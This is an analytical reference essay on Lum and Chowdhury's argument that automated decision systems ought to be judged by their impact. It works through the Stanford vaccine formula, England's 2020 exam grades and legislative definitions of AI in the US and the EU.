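# Lum and Chowdhury's essay "What is an 'algorithm'? It depends whom you ask"

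## The meanings of "algorithm" and the two cases behind the essay

"What is an 'algorithm'? It depends whom you ask" is an essay by the statistician Kristian Lum and the algorithm auditor Rumman Chowdhury, which MIT Technology Review published on February 26, 2021. Lum was then a research professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Chowdhury had just joined Twitter to run its team on machine-learning ethics. They argued that people should judge an automated system mainly by its impact on the people it affects, regardless of whether it is complex enough to be called an "algorithm". Lum announced the essay on Twitter the day it was published, in a post shared by PennNETS (2021), a Penn engineering program. She described the problem as differing views on what "counts" as an algorithm.

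The essay concerns automated decision systems, which are computational processes that make decisions about people or help someone make them. These systems can use any technique. Only some learn from data, and much of the disagreement over the word "algorithm" comes from that difference.

### What the word means

In its broad sense, an algorithm is a set of rules that precisely defines a sequence of operations, which is roughly how the computer scientist Harold Stone put it in 1971. It doesn't have to involve a computer. Tow Center's *Algorithmic Power* gives long division and recipes as examples of algorithms that people carry out. Textbook writers have tightened the idea in various ways. *A Specification's Realm* (2025) collects several of their definitions, including Donald Knuth's "finite set of rules" and a stricter one from Markov and Nagorny, who require the prescription to uniquely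 determine the course of the process. It concludes that the definitions all require instructions clear enough to follow without guessing. None of them requires the rules to be complicated or to come from data.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *What is an “algorithm”?*, Lum and Chowdhury explain that in these fields an algorithm is "the set of instructions a computer executes to learn from data". The result is a model, which may be a simple list of weights by which to multiply each input, or something much more complex.

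A made-up lender shows the difference. Suppose it has records of past loans, each with the borrower's income (x₁), the borrower's debts (x₂) and whether the borrower repaid (y, either 1 or 0). A standard learning procedure, least squares, searches for the three numbers w₀, w₁ and w₂ that make the sum of (y − w₀ − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² over all the records as small as possible. That search is the algorithm. The model is what comes out of it, a finished formula that scores the next applicant:

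score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Running the same search on another lender's records produces a different model, so it makes little sense to ask whether least squares is harmful. Lum and Chowdhury say in the same passage that the effects depend on the data and on where someone uses the resulting model.

In medicine, "algorithm" has its own meaning, which predates the current interest in AI. It usually refers to a flowchart or point score that clinicians write down to guide a decision, such as which patients need a scan, and that a committee can agree on in a meeting.

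Computer scientists do not agree on what the word means either. Rebelsky, who teaches computer science at Grinnell College, was surprised to read news stories about biased algorithms, because the stories described rules that another program had generated, which he would call heuristics. He agreed that many of them are biased and that somebody should answer for them. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out a shift in meaning in the work of the communications scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos, who defines an algorithm as a series of steps for solving a problem and then writes of algorithms that make mistakes and operate with biases. The second use does not make sense under the narrow technical definition, but it does if the word refers to a whole system at work in a hospital or a school, which is what most people outside the field mean by it.

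### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals had 5,000 doses of the Pfizer vaccine for a first round, far fewer than their staff needed, and administrators used a formula to decide who went first. Seven of the doses were to go to residents and fellows, the doctors still in training. Stanford had more than 1,300 of them, and many treated COVID-19 patients daily. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) quotes a letter in which the chief residents told the hospital's leaders that senior faculty who had worked from home since March were on the list.

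The formula fitted on a slide, which the hospital confirmed as genuine and which The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) printed. Every employee received a score between 0 and 3.48, and a higher score meant an earlier place in line. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, a San Francisco Chronicle story, and BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) between them list what earned points:

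- **Age.** Employees gained points at the two ends of the range, from about 65 up and from about 25 down.
- **Job.** Points depended on how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job role and department, on the percentage positive in that role and department, and on the role's share of all the coronavirus tests the hospital collected.
- **State guidelines.** Further points followed the vaccine guidance of the California Department of Public Health.

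The job measures look odd, and BigDATAwire wrote that it was unclear how "prevalence" differed from "percent positive", or how a role's share of tests reflected anybody's risk. That share presumably grows with the number of people in the role and how often they take a test, neither of which is a good measure of one nurse's risk. According to MIT Technology Review, the formula also had no term for contact with infected patients, a point Lünich and Kieslich (2022) repeat in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*.

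Two explanations have been given for the residents' low scores, and both could be true. Residents heard that the formula gave them zero points for "location". They rotate between units, so the hospital had no unit on file for them. "Location" is not among the reported variables, but the job-based variables are calculated by department, so a doctor without a department may well have received no points from them. The other explanation is age. Most residents are too old for the bonus given to the youngest staff and decades too young for the one given to the oldest. Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not noticed that almost none would fall within the first 5,000.

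Stanford declined to discuss the formula with the Chronicle, and the weight of each variable is not public, so **every figure in the table below is invented except the ceiling of 3.48.** The table assumes that age is worth up to 1.50 points, the job measures up to 1.48 and the state guidelines up to 0.50. The two employees are based on a comparison that Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, made on Twitter at the time.

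| Employee | Age | Job | Guidelines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, 68, working from home | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| Resident, 29, in the emergency room daily, no department on file | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same resident, credited with the emergency department | 0 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 1.98 |

Filling in the missing department raises the resident's score a lot, but she still ranks below the older physician. His job points are based on his department's record, so he loses no points by staying at home. With the other figures unchanged, she overtakes him only if the age bonus drops below 0.68.

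Where to set that bonus depends on what vaccination is meant to achieve. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, thought the formula aimed more at preventing deaths, which favors older staff, than at preventing infections, which favors staff exposed to the virus. Niraj Sehgal, the hospital's chief medical officer, defended it along similar lines. Giving more weight to severe illness moves younger staff down the list, while giving more to direct care of COVID-19 patients moves some other group down, perhaps at the expense of other equity goals.

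That is a fair point about weights in general, but it does not justify this formula. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the designers were right to think older people were at risk but wrong to ignore whether those people were treating COVID-19 patients. Sharif Vakili, one of the protesting residents, said that a hospital administrator runs no greater risk of catching the virus than a supermarket cashier, so working for a hospital is no reason to vaccinate the administrator first. Beam also said the designers could have found the problem with little effort by emailing staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, then checking who the formula ranked highest.

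The hospital's explanation varied with the speaker. On Friday, December 18, the day of the first injections, Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told protesting residents, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Lum and Chowdhury object to this way of talking because it deflects blame from the people who made the decisions. The hospital did better in its official statement that day, taking "complete responsibility" for errors in carrying out the plan. According to the chief residents, leaders had known of the mistake since Tuesday. Sehgal would not comment on that, but said the lists were drafts for review that people then took as final.

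Stanford dropped the formula at once. That evening the hospital gave out doses first come, first served, and one resident queued for 90 minutes. Administrators then asked department heads for the names of the people at highest risk. The new plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency rooms, intensive care and COVID-19 units at the top, though age and existing illness still counted. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose.

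Other hospitals had managed without the trouble. The University of California's medical center in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms into one priority group, and at least one surgeon there got her early appointment by lottery. The Chronicle contrasted this with Stanford's "mathematical algorithm". On Stone's definition, though, a priority group and a lottery make an algorithm too. (Markov and Nagorny might have balked at the lottery.)

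### Rules that people wrote

Experts set the rules in Stanford's formula, a small rule-based system that used no machine learning. According to BigDATAwire, machine learning would have involved choosing variables, collecting data, training a model on them, checking its performance, then adjusting the weights and testing again.

People understandably mistook the formula for something else, because it adds up points for each input and the lender's model above does nearly the same. Someone who saw only the two formulas could not tell that a committee had chosen the weights in one and a computer had fitted the weights in the other. The person who receives the score can rarely see where the weights came from.

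Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that researchers disagreed about whether Stanford's formula was an algorithm, since it was only a set of rules turned into numbers. By Knuth's definition, an algorithm is a set of rules. Rebelsky makes the opposite objection, that rules generated by a program are not an algorithm. If both objections are accepted, neither Stanford's formula nor the lender's model is an algorithm, and the word applies to very little of what the public argues about under that name.

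The confusion also appears in reference works. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry on the Stanford case. It accurately describes the system as a "rules-based formula" with three categories of points and a maximum of 3.48, but incorrectly lists the AI technique as "machine learning". The people who classified the incident also disagreed about the basis of the harm. One recorded age and another recorded geography, which roughly match the two explanations for the residents' low scores.

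MedCity News called the formula a "rule-based AI system". The label is partly defensible, because AI researchers spent decades building programs out of hand-written rules. But a reader who saw "AI" in 2020 was unlikely to picture a points table.

### England's exam grades

Four months before the Stanford protest, a larger system had failed in England. The pandemic had cancelled the 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, and the regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. It asked teachers for the grade they thought each student would have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, based on the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results. The model assigned those grades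 to students in the order of the teachers' ranking.

The model produced one grade per student per subject, and in classes of ordinary size it did not use the teacher's estimate of that grade. If it gave a school two A grades in chemistry, the student ranked third got a B at best, however sure the teacher was of an A. In very small classes, the teachers' grades counted in part or in full because there were too few past results to rely on.

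According to Ofqual's own figures, the model lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2 percent. Students received their results on August 13 and protested in the streets. On August 17 the government relented and let them have whichever was higher, the teacher's grade or the model's. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant" algorithm. The Star's *Mutant algorithms are coming for your education* (2020) took up the remark.

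This system is harder to classify than Stanford's. Officials chose the steps, but the numbers used in them came from years of exam data, so it was neither a points table from a committee nor a model whose rule was learned from data. There was little sign of the loss of control that "mutant" suggests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) considered the usual complaints about such systems, including undisclosed data, private vendors and calculations too obscure to follow, and found that none seemed to apply. Ofqual had set out its intentions publicly in April.

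## The argument for judging systems by their impact

Stanford's points table and England's exam model worked in different ways, but people objected to both for the same reason, which was what the results did to them. Lum and Chowdhury make a general argument out of cases like these. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The word "algorithm" has no agreed meaning.
2. In its broadest meaning, Stone's set of rules, it covers nearly everything, so an audit requirement based on it would too.
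3. A narrow meaning, such as a procedure that learns from data, leaves out simple systems that can do serious harm.
4. The same algorithm can help people in one setting and hurt them in another.
5. So anyone judging a system should start from its effects on people.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Stanford's formula is good evidence for the third, since it involved no machine learning. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) reach the same view in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* from a survey of local government, where even explicit formulas can play a large part in policy. They note that some researchers therefore prefer the term "automated decision-making systems", which draws attention to the human judgment a system assists or replaces.

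In the extract at beSpacific, Lum and Chowdhury give the fourth premise, that an algorithm may do more good than harm in one place and have quite different effects elsewhere. For example, Levy and colleagues describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become expensive users of public services in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. A health insurer could use the same scores to turn those people away.

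Levy and colleagues point out that even when the county uses the tool, it may rank young people too low, because they cost little now but may cost more, and suffer more, over the long term. Someone who checked only how well the tool predicts next year's costs would miss this.

### Evaluation and scope

The conclusion conflates two questions that are separate in practice. One is how to evaluate a system that somebody is already examining, and the other is which systems a law or audit requirement applies to.

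Premise 4 supports the claim about evaluation well. If the same scores can get people housed or get them refused insurance, nobody can judge the tool without looking at how people use it. The claim about scope has weaker support. Premises 2 and 3 are reasons not to define the scope as every set of rules, or as systems that learn, but they do not show that a definition based on impact would work. A law also cannot use a system's measured effects to decide whether to audit it, because those effects are measured in the audit. The law has to rely on the effects a system could plausibly have, which usually means relying on the kind of decision involved.

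Some auditors hold a strong version of the claim about evaluation. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by an auditor, defends audits that examine a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. On this view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong for some group, such as Black patients, and whoever repairs the system should trace the fault. Critics object that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination and still have flaws in its reasoning, but mathbabe replies that auditors do not care what the reasoning looks like.

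That reply is hard to reconcile with premise 4. Suppose a lender's model deducts points for living in a particular district, and almost none of this year's applicants live there. A test of outcomes finds nothing wrong. Next year the lender opens a branch in the district, and the model starts rejecting people who live there. An auditor who had read the weights would have predicted this. If effects depend on the setting, a clean result in one setting is little evidence about the next, and knowing how the system works is one of the few ways to guess what will happen there. Starting from effects is sound advice, but an auditor who looks only at effects will miss harms that have not happened yet.

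In 2018, New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems. Levy and colleagues recount that it spent its first several months failing to agree on how broadly to define them. Members debated whether an Excel spreadsheet could count. Under Lum and Chowdhury's approach, they would have asked a better question, which is what the spreadsheet was used for. The task force would then have covered a spreadsheet that ranks families for child-protection visits but not one that tracks office supplies. But the city was also reluctant to give the task force data on the systems it was using, and a rule based on impact is no easier to apply than any other if nobody will say what the systems do.

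When the Dutch government audited its own algorithms, the auditors chose nine, partly for their impact on citizens and businesses and partly for their risk of misuse, according to the German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They deliberately included simple decision trees as well as image recognition. Six of the nine failed to meet the requirements.

So people can choose systems by impact without settling what an algorithm is, at least when a government audits itself and can demand the documents. Besides impact, the Dutch auditors' framework covered governance, data, privacy and ordinary IT controls, and a system could fall short on those before anyone had shown that it hurt someone.

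### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Lum and Chowdhury quote a bill that already defined systems by their impact, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in April 2019. (The essay gives the bill's number as HR2291, but the House bill was H.R. 2231.) In the wording that beSpacific reproduces, an "automated decisionmaking system" is a computational process that makes a decision, or helps a person make one, "that impacts consumers". Machine learning, statistics and artificial intelligence appear only as examples of where such a process might come from, so a points table on a hospital's computer could qualify as easily as a neural network.

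On its own, that definition is broad enough to cover a program that picks which coupon to send a shopper, since that decision affects a consumer. The bill therefore would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large firms to assess the impact of only "high-risk" systems. Brookings' *How privacy legislation can help address AI* explains that "high-risk" depended on a system's potential impact on individuals. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) objected that this category was still broad because it included, among others, any system posing a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal data. The Center wanted Congress to study the problem further before legislating.

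Readers easily lost sight of how much the bill covered. MIT Technology Review, which later published the essay, reported at the time that big companies would have to audit their "machine-learning systems". That term covers far fewer systems than the bill's definition and would leave out the kind that caused the trouble at Stanford.

Later drafts moved the requirement of an effect on people into a separate term, "critical decision". The 2022 version applied to any larger company that "deploys any augmented critical decision process", a phrase quoted with disapproval in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations*. Clarke's 2025 bill, H.R. 5511, keeps the same structure. It defines an "automated decision system" as, roughly, any software or process that uses computation to produce a result on which somebody bases a decision. Like the 2019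 wording, this definition does not depend on technique, but it no longer mentions consumers. A "critical decision" is one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life, in fields such as education, employment, lending, health care and housing.

The newer wording is easier to apply because it uses the field of the decision as a proxy for much of the impact. It covers a spreadsheet that ranks mortgage applicants but not the coupon program, and nobody has to estimate harm first. However, somebody still has to judge what counts as "significant".

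Defining systems by their impact also doesn't change who has to comply. These bills place the duty on large companies, so the 2019 bill would not have covered an American exam regulator that copied England's model, however many students it marked down.

There is no evidence that the essay influenced the later drafts. The bill's sponsors had chosen a definition based on impact almost two years before the essay appeared, and the essay quotes their work. None of the versions has become law. Clarke introduced H.R. 5511 on September 19, 2025, and congress.wiki (2025) listed no further progress as of May 2026. The bill will lapse when Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

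### Whether the word deflects blame

Lum and Chowdhury open by claiming that calling a system an "algorithm" is often a way to deflect responsibility for human decisions. Stanford's staff did this when they blamed a "very complex algorithm" that was actually a formula short enough to fit on a slide. Levy and colleagues say that the formula worked correctly, in that it carried out the rules people had given it. OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine*, published two weeks after the essay, called the hospital's response "a familiar move".

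Whether the move succeeds is a separate question, which psychologists have partly tested. In the first experiment in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022), 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of any system, and rated it on six properties. The choice of term explained 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, but only 11 percent in how complex it seemed, the smallest share of the six. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system", "decision support system" or "computer". The researchers reported no such gap for "algorithm" or "computer program", so it is doubtful that "algorithm" sounds especially forbidding.

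In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris, who was either assigned to a repair job in a factory or rated on phone calls at a call center. Either "a manager" or a machine, called by one of six names, made the decision. Across both stories, people thought an "algorithm" was fairer and more trustworthy than "artificial intelligence". In the factory story, they trusted an "algorithm" less than a manager, but their trust in a "computer program" and a manager did not differ significantly. The name affected what people thought of the system. Langer and colleagues did not ask participants whom they would blame if the system went wrong.

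Other researchers have studied blame, with conflicting results. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Gaskell, in *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*, reports that the studies had more than 3,900 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. People felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and the other researchers attribute this to people being less inclined to see an algorithm as prejudiced. Outrage rose again when participants learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had built the algorithm. This fits the essay's point rather well, since the blame returned once participants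 knew about the people behind the system.

The explanation may be wrong. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster that shares an author with the earlier work, reported four studies with 1,252 participants. People saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act.

Algorithms seem to do little to protect public officials from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy gave Americans a story in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison. The researchers pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, who rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

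In Ozer and colleagues' first experiment, participants blamed a judge who followed an algorithm slightly more than a judge who decided alone, by 0.8 of a point, or about 9 percent of the scale. If algorithms deflected blame, participants would have blamed that judge less. They did blame the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Because the difference was small and disappeared in a second experiment on a new sample, the safest reading is that following the algorithm made no difference to how much people blamed the judge. In the second experiment, participants who thought the judge had handed over a duty to decide assigned more blame.

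An experiment in the Netherlands supports this argument. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people and found that they held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Participants assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. An agency trying to avoid blame would therefore do better to buy a system than to build one, which should concern people who write procurement rules.

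The studies may disagree because their settings differ. Bigman and colleagues asked about companies, while the other two teams asked about a judge and about public bodies, from whom people may expect more. But all three compared a decision involving an algorithm with a decision by people, whereas the essay's claim is about the effect of calling a committee's rules an "algorithm". A direct test would show everyone Stanford's points table, call it "the algorithm" for half of them and "the committee's points table" for the rest, then ask who was at fault. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that officials use the word when things go wrong and that it probably protects them less than they hope.

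The case for judging systems by their impact does not depend on whether the word "algorithm" misleads people. Stanford's medical residents would still have been at the back of the line for COVID-19 vaccines if nobody had been misled by the word.

### Reception

The essay's documented reception is modest and mostly concerns its definitions. The statistics and visualization blog FlowingData reprinted the passage on algorithms and models in *Definition of an algorithm* (2021), three days after the essay's publication, and credited it to Lum alone. beSpacific reprinted the same passage and the one on the 2019 bill.

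Levy and colleagues make the fullest use of the essay. They cite it for the difference between a training algorithm and the model it produces, and for Stanford's attempt to shift the blame. Like Lum and Chowdhury, they argue that definitions determine which systems a regulator can oversee.

The German Marshall Fund paper is the only policy document known to cite the essay. It does so in a footnote, to support the point that "algorithm" is a broad term that depends on context and that not all algorithms use AI. The paper then says that audit provisions are still mainly concerned with AI, and from there it uses "AI audit" and "algorithmic audit" interchangeably. No critic seems to have answered the essay by name.

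## The case for legal definitions based on technology

Unlike the American bills, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, first defines the systems it covers by how they work and then considers their uses. Supporters of a definition based on technology can agree with Lum and Chowdhury that a system's impact should decide how strictly the law treats it, but they want a firmer test for whether the law applies at all.

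The main advantage of a definition based on technology is that people can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. A bank knows whether it fitted a model to data, because its own staff would have done it. It is much less sure whether a judge will call the model's effect on customers "similarly significant", the phrase on which Clarke's 2025 bill partly depends. If the bank guesses wrong, it either pays for assessments it didn't have to do or breaks the law.

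Statutory wording has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) concludes that Congress must now get its definitions of AI right in the text, because it can no longer leave the job to agencies. This slightly overstates the change, since a statute can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. But if Congress writes "significant" without defining it or authorizing an agency to do so, judges will decide what it means.

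### New York City's task force

New York City found it hard to work with a definition that had no clear limits. Local Law 49, which created the city's 2018 task force, defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help people make them, and it mentioned machine learning only as an example. That May, Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed computer scientists, civil rights advocates and officials from the police and education departments, among others, to the task force, and they discussed the definition first.

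The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) never agreed on a better definition. Its official report gives the example of staff who type figures into a spreadsheet, add them up with a formula and look at the total. On a literal reading of the law, they might be using an automated decision system. Some members wanted to keep the wording broad so that it left out nothing important. Others feared that such broad recommendations would be impossible to carry out, and that the city would lose sight of the systems the law was meant to cover.

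At a council hearing in April 2019, nearly a year into the task force's work, its chairs admitted that they still had no consensus. AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical account edited by the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, discusses the hearing. One chair's testimony also revealed that the city did not plan to list the systems its agencies used. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

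Albert Fox Cahn, who attended meetings for a Muslim civil rights group until January 2019, thought the spreadsheet problem was a straw man. In Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, he recalls that officials warned of rules for "every calculator and Excel document", then offered to confine the inquiry to algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn replied that some of the most powerful automation still runs on Excel or simple scripts. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* gives a good example of an Excel formula that weights the factors deciding who can receive government benefits.

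Outside groups had less trouble agreeing on a definition, though they did not need the police department to sign it. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), which Cahn founded, noted that a coalition of them had agreed on one by August 2018.

The episode is good evidence against a definition with no limits but weaker evidence against a definition based on impact, because Local Law 49 didn't use one. The law covered any technique and any decision, however trivial. The 2019 federal bill at least required an effect on consumers.

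The task force eventually gave up on a new definition and proposed to rank systems by priority instead. Its criteria included how much a system affected people's liberty or finances, but also whether it used machine learning and how easy it was to explain. Chowdhury, then at Accenture, had been an expert panelist at the task force's public forums, so she probably knew about some of these difficulties when she and Lum wrote their essay.

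### Why learned systems might need their own rules

The best argument for the technological view concerns explainability. In the lender's formula, an extra dollar of income changes the score by w₁ for every applicant, and anyone with the formula can see that. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate calculations, so the effect of income can depend on every other input. Even a small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 15,301 adjustable numbers, and a doctor or loan officer would learn almost nothing from reading them. Tests on past cases help, but the network may still behave oddly on an unusual case.

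Simple rules can surprise people too. Beam suggested to Ross and Brodwin that Stanford's developers may have trusted their formula because they understood every factor in it. But the residents had a plausible explanation of the problem within days, and a newspaper could print the whole formula. If the hospital had used a neural network, no leaked slide could have shown the whole calculation. This is a good reason to demand more testing and better records from people who use learned systems, though it does not show that simple systems need no oversight.

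Supporters of a narrow definition can answer that other laws already deal with simple systems. American law against discrimination in hiring and lending applies to a checklist as well as to a neural network. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act leaves that regulation in place.

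Article 22, however, is a definition by impact, so anyone who relies on it concedes that a legislature can write one. It also covers only "solely" automated decisions, which leaves out those that a person genuinely reviews, and Stanford's chief medical officer said that the vaccine lists were drafts for review.

### The EU's two-step test

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after release but does not have to. Nearly all software runs on a machine and produces outputs, so the definition relies mainly on the word "infers" to distinguish AI systems from other software.

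Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, names two kinds of technique that make inference possible. One is machine learning, and the other is reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded, as in early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The recital excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons".

That makes the boundary awkward, because people also wrote the rules in the expert systems. Presumably an expert system counts because it combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered, whereas a points table only adds up points.

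The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February 2025 and reissued that July, try to mark the border with four exclusions:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimization, for example by using machine learning to speed up a physics simulation or share out a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database, and ordinary spreadsheet software.
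- Classical heuristics, meaning problem-solving methods that people programmed from experience.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

The second exclusion would have spared New York's task force much of its trouble, but it would probably also have exempted the benefits formula in Excel.

The guidelines are not very consistent. They count search methods as AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. They also treat medical expert systems as a leading example of AI, yet refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Someone whose software resembles either example will want legal advice on whether it counts as AI.

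The first exclusion started an argument because it mentions linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression is a close relative of the lender's formula. It also learns its weights from past records, but it turns the weighted total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

Banks have long used this method to estimate who will repay a loan, so a definition that excludes it would also exclude much automated lending.

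The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it serves to improve an optimization. The guidelines distinguish between making a system compute more efficiently and adjusting its "decision making models". A regression that decides who qualifies for public assistance adjusts the decision making, so on the Council's reading the exclusion does not cover it. The Council adds that, under recital 12, a capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing. The guidelines accept that the excluded models can infer, yet still class them as basic.

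The Council's argument is stronger, since learning from data is the recital's first example of how a system becomes able to infer. But the wording is loose enough for a bank to argue the opposite. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

The Council also complained of "strange reasoning", with some justification. The guidelines treat long use of a method as a sign that it is basic, although its age has no bearing on how it works. They also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Read literally, this rule would exempt a neural network that predicts no better than a simple average. Its developers could learn that it was exempt only by building and testing it, which removes much of the certainty that a definition based on technology is supposed to offer.

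Passing the test usually has no consequences, because the Act's second step ties duties to use and risk. The Act bans a few practices, requires transparency in some cases and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses in fields such as employment and education, though not every AI system in those fields is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This second step is close to what Lum and Chowdhury wanted, but it doesn't apply to a harmful system that fails the first step.

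The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028, so as of December 2026 there is little experience of how the two steps work together. The second step also needs interpreting, and Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk.

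### Three systems under three tests

The table shows how the AI Act might have classified Stanford's formula and England's exam model, although it never applied to either. It also includes a hypothetical neural network that a hospital has trained on old records to rank patients for treatment.

| System | Stone's definition of an algorithm | EU definition of an AI system | Definition by impact |
|---|---|---|---|
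| Stanford's vaccine formula | Yes | Probably not | Yes, it affects medical care |
| England's exam model | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, it affects education |
| Neural network that ranks patients | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ranking affects care |

Stone's definition lets everything in. Even the neural network, once trained, carries out a precise sequence of multiplications and additions.

Stanford's formula probably fails the EU test because a committee wrote its rules and the computer only added up the points. The exam model is harder to classify. Debevoise's *The UK School Algorithm Debacle* (2020) called it a "complex, but static, model" that was neither AI nor machine learning. But a static model could still meet the EU definition, which does not require a system to adapt after release. The model's use of past results to predict grades might count as "modelling" on the Irish Council's view, or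 as simple prediction on the Commission's.

So the EU definition clearly covers only the invented system, and it may cover neither of the two that people protested. The exam model also affected students unevenly. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that relying on teachers' grades in small classes meant better grades for private school students, whose classes tend to be smaller.

However, these examples favor Lum and Chowdhury's position. A clinic might use a spreadsheet to sort its waiting list by date of referral. That affects medical care too, so a definition by impact could easily cover it, but few people would want the clinic to commission an audit. A definition by technology correctly excludes the spreadsheet without anyone having to think about it.

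### Richardson's definitions and exemptions

Richardson (2022) argues in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* that weak definitions let harmful systems escape scrutiny. She objects to technical terms such as "linear regression" in statutes because judges and the public may not understand them, and because a list of current techniques goes out of date. One of her main examples is the gang database, in which police officers label people as gang members or affiliates. The labels rest largely on officers' judgment, yet prosecutors have used them to support conspiracy charges. A law limited to systems that learn might not cover such a database.

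Richardson offers two definitions, which she developed in workshops with other researchers. The broad one is for laws that only require investigation, such as a law ordering a city to list its systems. It covers any tool that uses computation to aid or replace government decisions or policy implementation, and it lists 25 possible functions, such as predicting and calculating. The narrow one is for laws that ban systems or impose demanding requirements such as audits. It covers systems that affect "opportunities, access, liberties, rights, and/or safety", and it lists only five functions. Both are written for government, though she thinks they could also apply to private firms.

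This division would have helped New York's task force, which was trying to find one definition for both an inventory and a set of restrictions. A broad definition does much less harm in an inventory than in restrictions.

Richardson deals with everyday software through exemptions, including one for email spam filters. These filters classify messages, often with statistical methods, but agencies do not use them to make decisions about the public. A filter might block an important email, but she considers any resulting harm to the public too speculative to count.

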